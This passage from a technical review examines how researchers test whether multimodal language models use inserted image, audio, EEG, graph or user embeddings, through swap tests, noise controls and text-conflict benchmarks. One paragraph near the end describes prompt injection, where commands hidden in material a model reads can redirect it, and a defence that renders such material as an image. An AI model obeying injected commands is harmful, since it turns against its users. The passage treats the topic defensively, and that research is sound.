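| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference covers only the questions it answered after both swaps.)

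LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. A test with only one kind of swap would have suggested that it uses X-rays a little. The other three language models do use the X-rays, though not very well. They changed about half the answers they should have and about a quarter of those they shouldn't have. The labels come from radiology reports and are imperfect. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

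A more local substitution is to cover part of the image. Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the researchers blacked out the region of the X-ray where a radiologist had marked the finding, and 3.0% when they blacked out an equally large area in a far corner. Gemma therefore used the marked region for some of its answers, but it kept about 70% of its correct answers when that region was covered.

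A similar replacement item must be chosen carefully. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, the replacement images come from the same narrow subcategory as the originals, and each question keeps the same number of images. The benchmark also replaces filenames in the questions with labels such as "Figure 1", since a filename could have revealed the swap. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked whether wrong images from the same field happened to show what the question asked about, and found two plausible cases among 3,000 training pairs.

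Scoring is also difficult, because the original answer is often no longer correct after a swap. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces mammograms with an unrelated photograph or a blank, then scores whether each reply matches the original answer and whether it is "none of the above", which is now correct. The swapping procedure itself may also disturb the model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces the attention keys and values at the image positions, and controls for this disturbance by also running the procedure with keys and values from the same image, which should change nothing.

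### Counting the answers that change

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so most of these studies also report the share of answers that change. For N questions with texts tᵢ, original embeddings vᵢ and replacements vᵢ′, this share is

(1/N) · (number of i for which f(tᵢ, vᵢ) ≠ f(tᵢ, vᵢ′)),

where f is the model's answer. Different papers call it the flip rate, image sensitivity or swap sensitivity.

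The share of answers that should change when the images are replaced depends on the questions. If the answer is yes for a fraction p of yes-or-no questions, and each image is replaced with a random one for which the answer is yes with the same probability, a model that reads every image correctly changes 2p(1 − p) of its answers. This share is at most half, and it falls to 18% when one answer is correct 90% of the time.

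In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, using the right image, a grey one and a random one from the same benchmark. Their RL(image) version, which had reinforcement learning on medical questions with images, changed 39.8% of its answers when it received random images. They conclude that the other 60.2% did not depend on the image, without allowing for the possibility that some of those answers stayed the same because the new image supported them too.

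Results on VQA-RAD, one of the four benchmarks, show that the share of changed answers and the loss of accuracy can support opposite conclusions.

| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, random image | Loss | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54% | 45% | 9 points | 43% |
| RL(image) | 63% | 46% | 17 points | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues interpret the lower share of changed answers as a sign that training weakened the model's dependence on images. It is at least as plausible that training strengthened it. Of the original model's 43 changed answers, nine more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For the trained model, the difference was 17 out of 29 changes. The trained model changed its answers less often, but its accuracy depended more on having the right image. However, 100 questions are too few to settle which interpretation is correct. On another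 benchmark, PathVQA, a version trained on text scored 9 points higher with random images than with the right ones, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero.

The accompanying text also affects how many answers change. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model, 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient. Without the radiologist's written report, 20.94% of the answers changed. With the original report in the prompt, only 4.26% did, although the model could read something from the X-ray in both cases.

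Yes-or-no answers don't show smaller effects, so they also measured how much each swap changed the model's preference, log p(yes) − log p(no). The average change was 0.69 with the report and 2.31 without it. With the report and a slightly different prompt, 32.2% of the preferences changed by more than 0.5, but only 4.7% of the answers changed. The new X-ray therefore often shifted the model's preference without changing its answer.

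Much of this movement had little to do with the finding in question. Where the swap changed the finding's label, the preference moved towards the new label 57.9% of the time with the report and 65.4% without it, compared with the 50% expected from random movement. Without the report, the model almost always answered yes to five of the 14 questions, so swaps could hardly change those answers. The labels come from written reports, so they are an imperfect guide to what the X-rays show.

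A model that seldom changes its answers is not necessarily reliable. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested medical models on rephrased questions. MedGemma-27B was the most consistent, changing only 9.4% of its answers when the wording changed. But it also gave the same answer to 85.0% of the questions when a grey image replaced the X-ray, so it was probably consistent partly because it made little use of the image.

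### When silence changes the answer

A changed answer shows that a model is sensitive to an embedding, but the model may not be using what the embedding represents. Li, Lin and Lee (2025) demonstrated this in *When Silence Matters* with audio that contained no useful information. They gave audio-language models written problems in arithmetic, science and general knowledge that can be solved without sound. They then added five seconds of silence, faint random noise or an everyday sound such as rain, and counted how many answers changed between right and wrong.

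Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15% of the arithmetic problems right both without audio and with silence, but 10.16% of its answers changed between right and wrong, about 5% in each direction. Silence lowered Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy by one point and changed 12.96% of its answers. Both models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. A small disturbance early in a long calculation may have changed the steps that followed. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote over eight sampled answers, silence changed only 4.32% of the Qwen model's results, so many of the changes were probably on problems where no answer was clearly the most probable.

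The same data also help explain why removing the embedding is a poor test. Adding silence where there had been no audio changed 10.16% of the Qwen model's arithmetic answers between right and wrong, while replacing silence with noise changed 5.7%. The presence of a clip therefore had a larger effect than its content. In a test that removes the vectors and leaves only the text, some of the difference may likewise come from whether vectors are present rather than from what they contain.

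Two checks help distinguish a model that uses an input from one that is merely sensitive to it. One compares the effect of a meaningful swap with that of a meaningless one. The other tests whether the new answer fits the new item, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with the opposite-label X-rays. X-rays changed Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers without guiding them, much as silence did with the audio models.

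### Training on brain signals and testing on noise

All the swaps so far test whether an already trained model's answers depend on the embedding. An experimenter can also train a new model with the substitute from the start. If the new model scores as well as the original, the benchmark does not require the information missing from the substitute. As with a text-only test, though, the original model may still have used that information.

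Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, did both in a single experiment. They examined models meant to turn brain activity into text. People read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while scalp electrodes recorded their brain signals (electroencephalography, or EEG). An encoder turned 840 measurements per word into embeddings, and a pretrained text model such as BART or T5 had to produce the sentence the person was reading. The researchers trained each model on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on either EEG or random numbers.

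They also varied how the model generated text. Earlier work had tested models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words at each step so that it has to predict only the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in actual use nobody knows the correct previous words. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which roughly measure the percentage of generated words that also appear in the correct sentence.

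| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, its own words | T5, teacher forcing | T5, its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 43.50 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 43.53 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 43.47 | 15.95 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 43.63 | 15.54 |

The BART model trained on EEG scored the same on noise as on EEG when tested with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words. A model that had never received a brain signal scored just as well, so the score did not depend on EEG in either training or testing. BART could predict many of the words from the correct words before them, as its original training had taught it to do.

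Without teacher forcing, the scores fell by about two thirds and the sentences were unrelated to what people had read. For a review that called a film neither good nor monstrous, the model trained and tested on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The model trained and tested on noise also produced a biography beginning "He was". With teacher forcing, both models had produced the same garbled sentence, which shared several words with the original.

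Teacher forcing made the scores look respectable, which hid the failure, but a noise control would have revealed it under either method. Only T5 showed any hint of an effect, losing about a point when noise replaced EEG at test time, both here and on a second mixture of recordings. This may be chance, since the T5 models trained and tested on noise scored within 1.1 points of those trained and tested on EEG, and Jo and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs.

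The experiment leaves open whether EEG contains any information about the sentence. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison with eight models on the same kind of recordings and again found no statistically distinguishable difference. They suspected that the problem lay in the data. Brain signals from the same person drift over hours and days, and a model would need repeated readings of the same sentence to separate the sentence's effect on the signal from this drift, but the recordings did not include any.

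They therefore recorded two people over eight days, each silently recalling the same sentences 4 or 16 times. They also changed the models' task from generating words to predicting a vector close to the embedding a separate text model produced for the sentence. The score is the correlation between the two vectors.

On this test, the models finally did better with EEG than with noise. The BART-based model reached a correlation of 0.149 with EEG and 0.060 with noise, and the best model reached 0.171 and 0.065. This advantage depended on the repetitions. When new sentences replaced them, the BART-based model's correlation with EEG fell to 0.060, the same as with noise.

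Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that turning EEG into text is feasible, but the generated text had still not improved. On the same repeated recordings, the BART-based model's BLEU-1 score was 14.36 with EEG and 14.18 with noise. The test recordings also included sentences used in training, and adding training sentences from outside the test set did not help. The models may therefore have learned to recognise familiar sentences, which is easier than decoding new ones. The signals apparently contain some information about the sentence, but no language model in this experiment turned it into text.

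### Removing the language model from a forecaster

In the influential study *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) kept the inserted embeddings and changed the language model instead. They took three of the systems that then forecast electricity use, traffic or illness by cutting a series of measurements into short pieces, projecting them into vectors and passing those through GPT-2 or Llama. They removed the language model or replaced it with a single small layer, then retrained the rest.

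The study compared each system with its three simplified versions on 13 datasets, using two measures of error. At least one simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Choosing the best of three versions favours the simplified side, but the simplified versions also trained much faster. On weather data, Time-LLM had about 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while its simplified versions took about two minutes.

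They then shuffled the measurements in the input. On one set of electricity-transformer data, this raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8%, so the system clearly used the order of its input. Shuffling raised the error of the version without a language model by 56.0%. The paper's introduction reports "no appreciable change in performance", but it was the difference between the two versions that hardly changed, which suggests that the language model did not contribute any special ability to handle sequences. On a much smaller set of illness data, however, shuffling hurt two of the three systems more than their versions without a language model (Time-LLM's error rose by 99.0% with the language model and 76.5% without it).

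These results come from GPT-2 and an early Llama making purely numerical forecasts, so they are mainly of historical interest. They are still a useful warning that a system can make good use of its vectors while its language model adds nothing.

### Removing the links from a graph

Retraining can also remove one kind of information from the embeddings and leave the rest. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, did this with graphs in which each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract or a web page. They compared LLaGA's tree template with a version that receives only the central node. They also replaced GraphToken's graph network, which passes information along the links, with a plain network that processes each node separately. The table gives accuracy in assigning nodes to categories.

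| Dataset | LLaGA, tree template | LLaGA, central node only | GraphToken, graph network | GraphToken, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.07% | 85.42% | 87.64% | 87.09% |
| Citeseer | 80.31% | 77.74% | 80.20% | 79.39% |
| Pubmed | 92.56% | 94.84% | 92.24% | 94.76% |
| School | 66.43% | 91.13% | 67.87% | 90.17% |
| Roman Empire | 48.56% | 62.24% | 36.51% | 65.39% |
| Amazon Ratings | 40.97% | 40.38% | 40.52% | 40.78% |
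| Average | 69.48% | 75.29% | 67.50% | 76.26% |

On average, the versions without links did better by six to nine points. Almost all of this gap came from School and Roman Empire, where linked nodes often belong to different categories and information from neighbours can be misleading. Over the other four datasets, the tree template averaged 75.5% and the central node alone 74.6%, while the graph network and the plain network were within half a point of each other. When the task was to predict which nodes are linked, GraphToken's two versions were nearly equal, at 75.5% with the graph network and 75.2% with the plain one.

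Xu and colleagues conclude that language models depend mainly on the meaning of the node texts and make little use of graph structure. This conclusion applies to the links between nodes, not to the inserted embeddings as a whole. The LLaGA version given only the central node still receives that node's text as a projected vector, and the prompt contains no other information about the node. Its 91% on School must therefore come largely from using the vector. That is far above the 64.75% that one of the graph networks scored in every run, which may be the score for always choosing the most common category.

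These models were trained without the links, so the comparison also does not show whether a model trained with links uses them. The GTEval study tests this in models that are already trained by attacking the graph structure.

Xu and colleagues also got mixed results on three molecule datasets, where the links are chemical bonds and don't just reflect similar texts. On BBBP, a graph network scored 60.29% and the plain network 54.57%. On BACE, the best graph network and the plain network tied at 58.99%. On HIV, all of them scored about 96.8%, but more than 96% of the compounds are inactive, so a model that always answered "inactive" would do about as well.

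### Users and products as vectors

In recommendation tasks, the text may contain very little to fall back on. Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, started with records of which users had chosen which products, songs or films. They used a standard method to turn these records into one vector per user and one per item. The product of a user's vector and an item's vector estimates how much the user would like the item. Two small projectors then mapped the vectors into the input of OpenLLaMA-3B, where they replaced the ID numbers of the user and items.

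In the harder of the two tasks, the model has to predict a user's next item without the user's history in the prompt. On Amazon beauty products, the correct item was among the model's top ten suggestions 7.30% of the time, compared with 0.65% for the best text-only model, which received an ID number in place of the vector. The figures were 6.97% and 2.75% on music, and 4.19% and 2.10% on films. With the language model frozen and only the projectors trained, the result on beauty products was still 3.70%, so an unmodified language model could already get useful information from the vectors.

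This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the user embedding, since nothing else in the prompt describes the user's tastes. However, the text-only figures come from an earlier project with its own training, and a better-trained model could gain simply by recommending popular items to everyone. Hossain and colleagues did not replace one user's embedding with another's. That would be a stronger test, because popularity could not explain recommendations that matched the second user's tastes.

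## Keeping the embedding and changing the words around it

An experimenter can also reverse the substitution test by keeping the vectors and changing the words around them. Someone who understands the garage photograph can say which type of vehicle it shows, name a type it doesn't show, or choose from a new list of types. A model that has only learned to match certain vectors with certain answers may fail at these new requests even though it uses the vectors.

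### Four changes to one request

GTEval, a set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to six published graph models. The researchers used the released weights without further training. They gave each model the same graph tokens with different instructions. One of their examples is a paper titled "HarDNN: Feature Map Vulnerability Evaluation in CNNs", which belongs to the category "cs.LG (Machine Learning)". The original instruction lists 40 categories and asks which one the paper belongs to. They changed it in four ways:

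- Rephrasing makes the same request in slightly different words, so the answer stays the same.
- Relabelling replaces the list with broader categories, so the answer becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".
- Reversing asks for the least probable category. The score covers only papers that the model first classified correctly, and the model succeeds unless it gives the same category again.
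- Randomising replaces the request with an irrelevant sentence, "the ducks are planning to organize a concert in the park", followed by the usual list. The model succeeds if it names no category.

They wrote ten versions of each change. The table gives average scores over each model's own datasets, so it is safer to compare scores within a row than between rows. For comparison, the last row shows GPT-3.5, which received each paper's text but no graph tokens.

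| Model | Original | Rephrased | New labels | Least probable | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.29% | 81.54% | 13.52% | 2.70% | 3.03% |
| InstructGLM | 82.44% | 56.42% | invalid output | 14.63% | invalid output |
| GOFA | 69.98% | 68.74% | 74.56% | 3.00% | 4.13% |
| GraphGPT | 53.96% | 44.14% | 36.49% | 47.61% | 82.37% |
| TEA-GLM | 47.47% | 35.73% | 35.28% | 55.52% | 60.31% |
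| GraphTranslator | 26.59% | 16.02% | 20.90% | 70.71% | 91.11% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 66.76% | 67.77% | 60.26% | 89.60% | 97.45% |

LLaGA handled rephrasing well. But when the instruction asked for the least probable category, it repeated its original answer about 97% of the time, and it named a category just as often in reply to the sentence about ducks. That sentence has no correct reply, and a list of categories might lead a model to choose one, but GPT-3.5 hardly ever did.

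GOFA failed the last two tests as badly as LLaGA, but it handled new labels at least as well as the old ones. It had evidently not tied its vectors to particular label names, but it classified papers regardless of the request. GOFA's graph tokens come from a language model that compresses the papers' text and links, which may make the tokens easier for a second language model to connect with unfamiliar labels.

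High scores in the last two columns are weak evidence. A model that picked one of 40 categories at random would avoid its original answer 97.5% of the time, and a model that produced only gibberish would score 100% on the ducks. GraphTranslator classified barely a quarter of papers correctly to begin with, so its high scores may just come from erratic output. LLaGA's low scores are much more informative, because a model can't repeat its original answer that consistently by chance.

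### Attacking the links

Zhang and colleagues also tampered with the graphs to test what the models' answers depend on. They used an attack that changes links to cause misclassifications, making at most as many changes for each node as it has links. As a baseline, they included a conventional graph network, which depends heavily on links.

| Model | Receives the node's text in words | Before | After | Relative change |
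|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | No | 63.30% | 16.70% | −73.65% |
| LLaGA | No | 89.79% | 54.40% | −39.30% |
| GraphGPT | Yes | 49.69% | 50.73% | +2.09% |
| TEA-GLM | Yes | 45.82% | 45.80% | −0.04% |

They conclude that these language models don't understand graph tokens well and rely heavily on text. That is plausible for GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The attack changes only the links, so a model could still get a paper's subject from its graph tokens and be unaffected. The result does show that these two models' accuracy hardly depends on the neighbourhood. Showing that they ignore graph tokens altogether would require keeping the paper's text and replacing the tokens.

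The conclusion doesn't hold for LLaGA. It classifies 84% of papers correctly with no text about the paper in its prompt, so it must be using the graph tokens. Its drop in accuracy under attack shows that it also uses the links, even though versions that Xu and colleagues retrained without links did about as well on the same datasets.

### A memorised mapping is not reliance on text

LLaGA therefore fails in almost the opposite way to a model that falls back on the text, because its answers depend on the vectors and little on the request. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that it has memorised a mapping from vectors to labels.

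LLaGA's training makes this likely. It adjusts only the projector, so that the projector produces vectors that lead to the right output. If the same few instructions accompany every example, the projector can learn to produce vectors that push the language model towards "cs.LG (Machine Learning)" regardless of the instruction. Such vectors would work somewhat like a soft prompt that triggers a particular label.

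Most of the other tests would miss this fault, which appears only when the model is given a new request. LLaGA would do badly without its graph tokens, and if an experimenter substituted another paper's tokens, it would probably name that paper's category. Both results are what we would expect from a model that uses the tokens.

Conversely, a model that ignores its graph tokens could do well on GTEval if the prompt includes the paper's abstract, since it could work out the least probable category from the abstract alone. This may be why GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which receive the node's text, beat LLaGA on the reversed request.

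Measurements inside the models fit this account. In LLaGA, papers from the same category cluster more tightly after the projector than before it, so the vectors contain the relevant information and training has organised them by label. Both LLaGA and GraphGPT attend to the graph tokens to some extent in early, middle and late layers. But LLaGA attends least to the words that distinguish a changed request from the original, such as "least probable", whereas GraphGPT attends to them at least as much as to the graph tokens or the rest of the instruction. Attention weights don't prove that a word affects the answer, but LLaGA's pattern is what we would expect if the model doesn't respond to the change.

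### More varied instructions, and graphs in words

One remedy is to train on more varied instructions. Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with rephrased and relabelled requests, keeping the amount of training data the same. They left out reversed and irrelevant requests, which have no known correct answer to train on. On the three datasets they used, LLaGA's score on relabelled requests rose from about 16% to 89.89%, and its score on the original request rose slightly.

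Both models did worse on the requests left out of training. LLaGA's score for the least probable category fell from about 2.7% to 1.56%, and it now named a category every time it read about the ducks. On the same two tests, GraphGPT fell from 47.61% to 27.74% and from 82.37% to 66.39%. LLaGA may simply have learned a second mapping, from vectors to the new labels, and both models had become more likely to name a category.

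Another option is to describe the graph in words. Given such a description, GPT-3.5 followed the changed requests much better than the graph models, but it was less accurate than LLaGA on the original request. GPT-4o was also less accurate, scoring 70.11% to LLaGA's 87.45% on Cora, a set of computer-science papers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graph tokens, because LLaGA was trained on the task and the GPT models weren't. A fairer comparison would train a single language model on both kinds of input. The GPT results do show that the changed requests are reasonable and that a language model can follow them.

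### Text that contradicts a picture

GTEval changes what the text asks for, whereas a conflict test gives the model a statement that contradicts the inserted embedding. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first large tests of this kind on ten image models. They had GPT-4o write a false description for each question, plausible enough to lead to a wrong answer on its own. They also warned the model in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

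Their measure is the text preference ratio. They collect each model's answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and keep only the questions where the two differ. The ratio is p_text/(p_text + p_image), where p_text and p_image are the shares of questions on which the model, given both image and text, repeats its text-only or image-only answer. The table gives this ratio for several of the models when the text is false. In the web-page test, the image is a screenshot and the text is the page's code with a false brand name inserted.

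| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6% | 82.7% | 67.6% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", but not every model showed it. When false text was present, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs fell from 79.45% to 28.69%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly. All these models are now old, so the differences between them are more useful than their accuracy rates.

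Instructions to focus on the image made little difference. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average ratio was 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text and 14.2% with one to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image made Phi-3.5 follow the text more often.

Fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples, which included false, accurate and irrelevant descriptions, had a much larger effect. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 28.69% to 71.25%. Accuracy with correct text fell from 92.32% to 87.56%, so the model also made less use of helpful text.

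Whether models rely on the image or the text also depends on how hard the image is to read. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that misstate the number of objects in an image. As the true number rises, models stop correcting the prompt. People also find large groups harder to count at a glance, so this pattern might come from uncertainty about the image rather than a general preference for text.

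### Text that contradicts a recording

Changing the text had an even larger effect on audio models. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) paired recordings with accurate, false and irrelevant descriptions, and told seven models that a description might be any of these. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 87.5% with no description to 1.5% with a false one. The most resistant model, Audio-Flamingo2, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

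When the description was false, three of the seven models scored zero on recognising emotions in speech, and three others scored 0.1%. But the seven models had scored only 24.5–49.9% without any description, so they often got the answer wrong from the audio alone. To avoid this problem, *Beyond Text Following* (2026) tests a model on the same audio with and without the contradicting text. It counts the model as failing to choose the audio only if the model favours the audio's answer without the text and the text's answer with it.

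*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 57,602 conflicts in eight languages. Each conflict pairs recorded speech with a transcript that changes one detail, such as "three cats" to "five cats", and the model must choose between the two versions. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be wrong and an instruction to answer from the audio, so a model that chooses the transcript's version also fails to follow an instruction.

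| Model | Correct from audio alone | Follows the false transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

As a control, Billa replaced the audio with an automatic transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts. Gemini followed the false text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. The models could therefore follow the instruction when both sources were text. Billa concludes that they can recognize the speech but have trouble using it when a text contradicts it.

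Another possible explanation is that the model is less certain of what it hears than its accuracy suggests. With only two options, it can be right 97% of the time while being much less certain of each word than if it had read a transcript. The control also used only recordings in which the automatic transcript had the key word right. Gemini followed the false transcript about four times as often in Chinese as in English, although its accuracy from audio alone was similar (96.2% in Chinese and 97.7% in English). Accuracy alone can't show whether this difference reflects hidden uncertainty or a problem in how the model weighs the audio and the transcript.

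Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often Gemini followed the transcript in English and Japanese. It did so 19.0% of the time with the usual warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Asking the model to write its own transcript first raised the rate to 33.0%.

Billa takes the 3.8% as a sign that lowering trust in the text works better than telling the model to ignore it. But if a model is told that the transcript is deliberately false and has only two options, it can choose the option that contradicts the transcript without using the audio.

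The same shortcut complicates a training experiment on Ultravox. Training only the projector on examples where audio and text conflict raised the rate of following text from 49.4% to 75.9%, while training small additions to the language model lowered it to 25.5%. Billa infers that the problem is mainly how the language model weighs its sources. However, both kinds of training cut accuracy from audio alone from 80.1% to about 55%, close to guessing. The model with the trained projector may have followed text more often only because it could barely answer from audio. The other version is harder to explain, because it was nearly as bad at answering from audio alone but chose the audio's answer in about three quarters of conflicts. It may have learned to reject the transcript's answer when the prompt warns of errors.

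*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) balanced its design by using both versions of each sentence as audio and as text. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of conflicts when the text came after the audio, but in only 47–50% when the text came first. Ultravox followed the text in 56–66% of conflicts in either order. Phi-3.5 had followed the text more when it came first, so the models don't consistently favor the earlier or the later source.

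Qwen2-Audio followed the text almost always in the test by Wang and colleagues, 63% of the time in Billa's, and between 47% and 71% of the time in this one. How often a model follows the text therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

### When following the text is reasonable

Whether a model should follow the text depends on how often the text is right and how well the model can interpret the other source. Qwen2-Audio recognised the emotion in a recording 41.8% of the time without a description. If more than 41.8% of the descriptions are accurate, it would do better to follow them all than to ignore them all. On questions about everyday sounds, it scored 87.5% from audio alone, so the descriptions would have to be right more often than that.

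Whether training against text bias improves accuracy also depends on how often the text is true. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on recordings with mismatched text. On emotions, this raised its accuracy with false descriptions from 0% to 43.8%, but lowered its accuracy with true ones from 100% to 60.6%. If a share q of descriptions is true, the original model's overall accuracy is q and the fine-tuned model's is 0.606q + 0.438(1 − q). The original model is therefore more accurate when more than about 53% of descriptions are true.

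Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from a bias towards one source. They gave four image models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers, and made one or both harder to read. They blurred pictures and replaced words in the passages at random. They then predicted each model's preference with the formula

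s = π + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V.

Here s is the log ratio of the probability of the text's answer to that of the image's answer when the model has both sources, and π is the same log ratio when the model has only the question. Adding only the text changes π by e_T, and adding only the image changes it by e_V. If both weights, β_T and β_V, were 1, the model would combine the sources as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence. A ratio β_T/β_V above 1 means the model gives the text extra weight relative to the image.

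The researchers fitted the weights on examples with at most one degraded source, then tested them on new examples with both sources degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in preferences for three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3. It did better than a rule that follows whichever source is more decisive on its own.

With clear pictures and intact passages, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, presumably because a passage states the answer and a picture needs interpreting. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds of the weight it gave images. On photographs of real-world scenes, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so the text still had nearly twice the influence (2.88 × 0.675 ≈ 1.94). On scanned documents, it was only 1.44 times as strong, so the image had slightly more influence (1.44 × 0.661 ≈ 0.95). A model can therefore follow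 the text most of the time even if it gives more weight to images.

This is a good reason not to infer a bias from a high rate of following text, but it doesn't make the behaviour safe. The formula measures only the evidence that the model extracts, which may be less than the input contains. A model that reads X-rays poorly will extract little evidence from even a clear one, so it could follow a mistaken report and still fit the formula.

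In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) also report evidence against a fixed preference for text. They showed six open models a picture of one arithmetic problem and the text of another, then made one of the two harder to read. For five models, damaging the text shifted preferences more than damaging the picture. When a chart disagreed with a written report, damaging the chart had the larger effect on all six. Two more capable models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, behaved the same way on charts. The two tasks differ in several respects, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

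A picture can also conflict with what a model expects, even when the prompt contains no false statement. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used images such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. Across eleven open models, answers matched the image in 64–82% of cases. They matched it less often when the image was blurred or the expectation was stronger. But these two factors explained only 3–10% of the variation between cases, perhaps because the level of blur is a crude measure of how much a model can see.

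They also tested three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on crops of the images. The models' answers depended on what the crop showed. They gave the image's answer 83–91% of the time when the crop showed the unexpected object, and 30–51% when it showed a random area of the same size.

Designers of some systems want the model to favour the text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models two incompatible instructions, one typed and one written inside an image. The models followed either kind almost perfectly on its own. When the two conflicted, the models were between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as likely to follow the typed one. The paper uses this preference to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model reads. The defence turns that material into an image. The same preference can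 do harm in a voice assistant. Billa gives the example of a user who corrects a misunderstanding aloud while the written conversation history still contains the error.

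## Looking inside the model: information that is present but not used

When a model follows a false caption, its answer doesn't show whether it failed to read the picture or read it but relied more on the caption. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for the picture's contents in the vectors the model computes before answering. They often find the right answer there even when the model gives a wrong one. But a vector can contain information that no later step uses, so finding it there doesn't prove that the model used it.

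### Four measurements and a small example

Four kinds of measurement are common. In the table, a state is the vector that a layer produces at one position.

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on the inserted positions | How heavily the model weighted each position | Whether those positions held information about the item, and whether later layers used it |
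| Probes | That a classifier can recover some information from the states | Whether the model recovers it too |
| Matching vectors to words | That a vector resembles those the model has for certain words | Whether the resemblance affects the answer |
| Blocking or replacing states | That the answer changes when the states do | Whether the model works the same way when nobody interferes |

Suppose a model has to name the colour of the SUV in the garage photograph, and the position that produces the answer attends to only two image patches, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.2. The value at A is (1, 0) in every photograph. The value at B is (0, 5) for a black SUV and (0, −5) for a white one. The weighted sum is (0.8, 1) for a black SUV and (0.8, −1) for a white one. Patch A gets four times as much attention as B but provides no information about the colour.

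A probe trained on these sums could tell black from white perfectly by the sign of the second number. But if the later layers respond only to the first number, the model gives the same answer for both cars, and the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

Blocking comes closer to a test of use, because it changes the computation and shows what happens to the answer. The experimenter sets the weight on B to zero. The weights must still add up to 1, so the weight on A rises to 1 and the sum becomes (1, 0). Both numbers have changed, so a new answer might have nothing to do with colour. Replacing the value at B with the one from a photograph of a white car avoids this problem, because it changes only the second number. If the model now answers "white", it was getting the colour from B.

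### Attention weights

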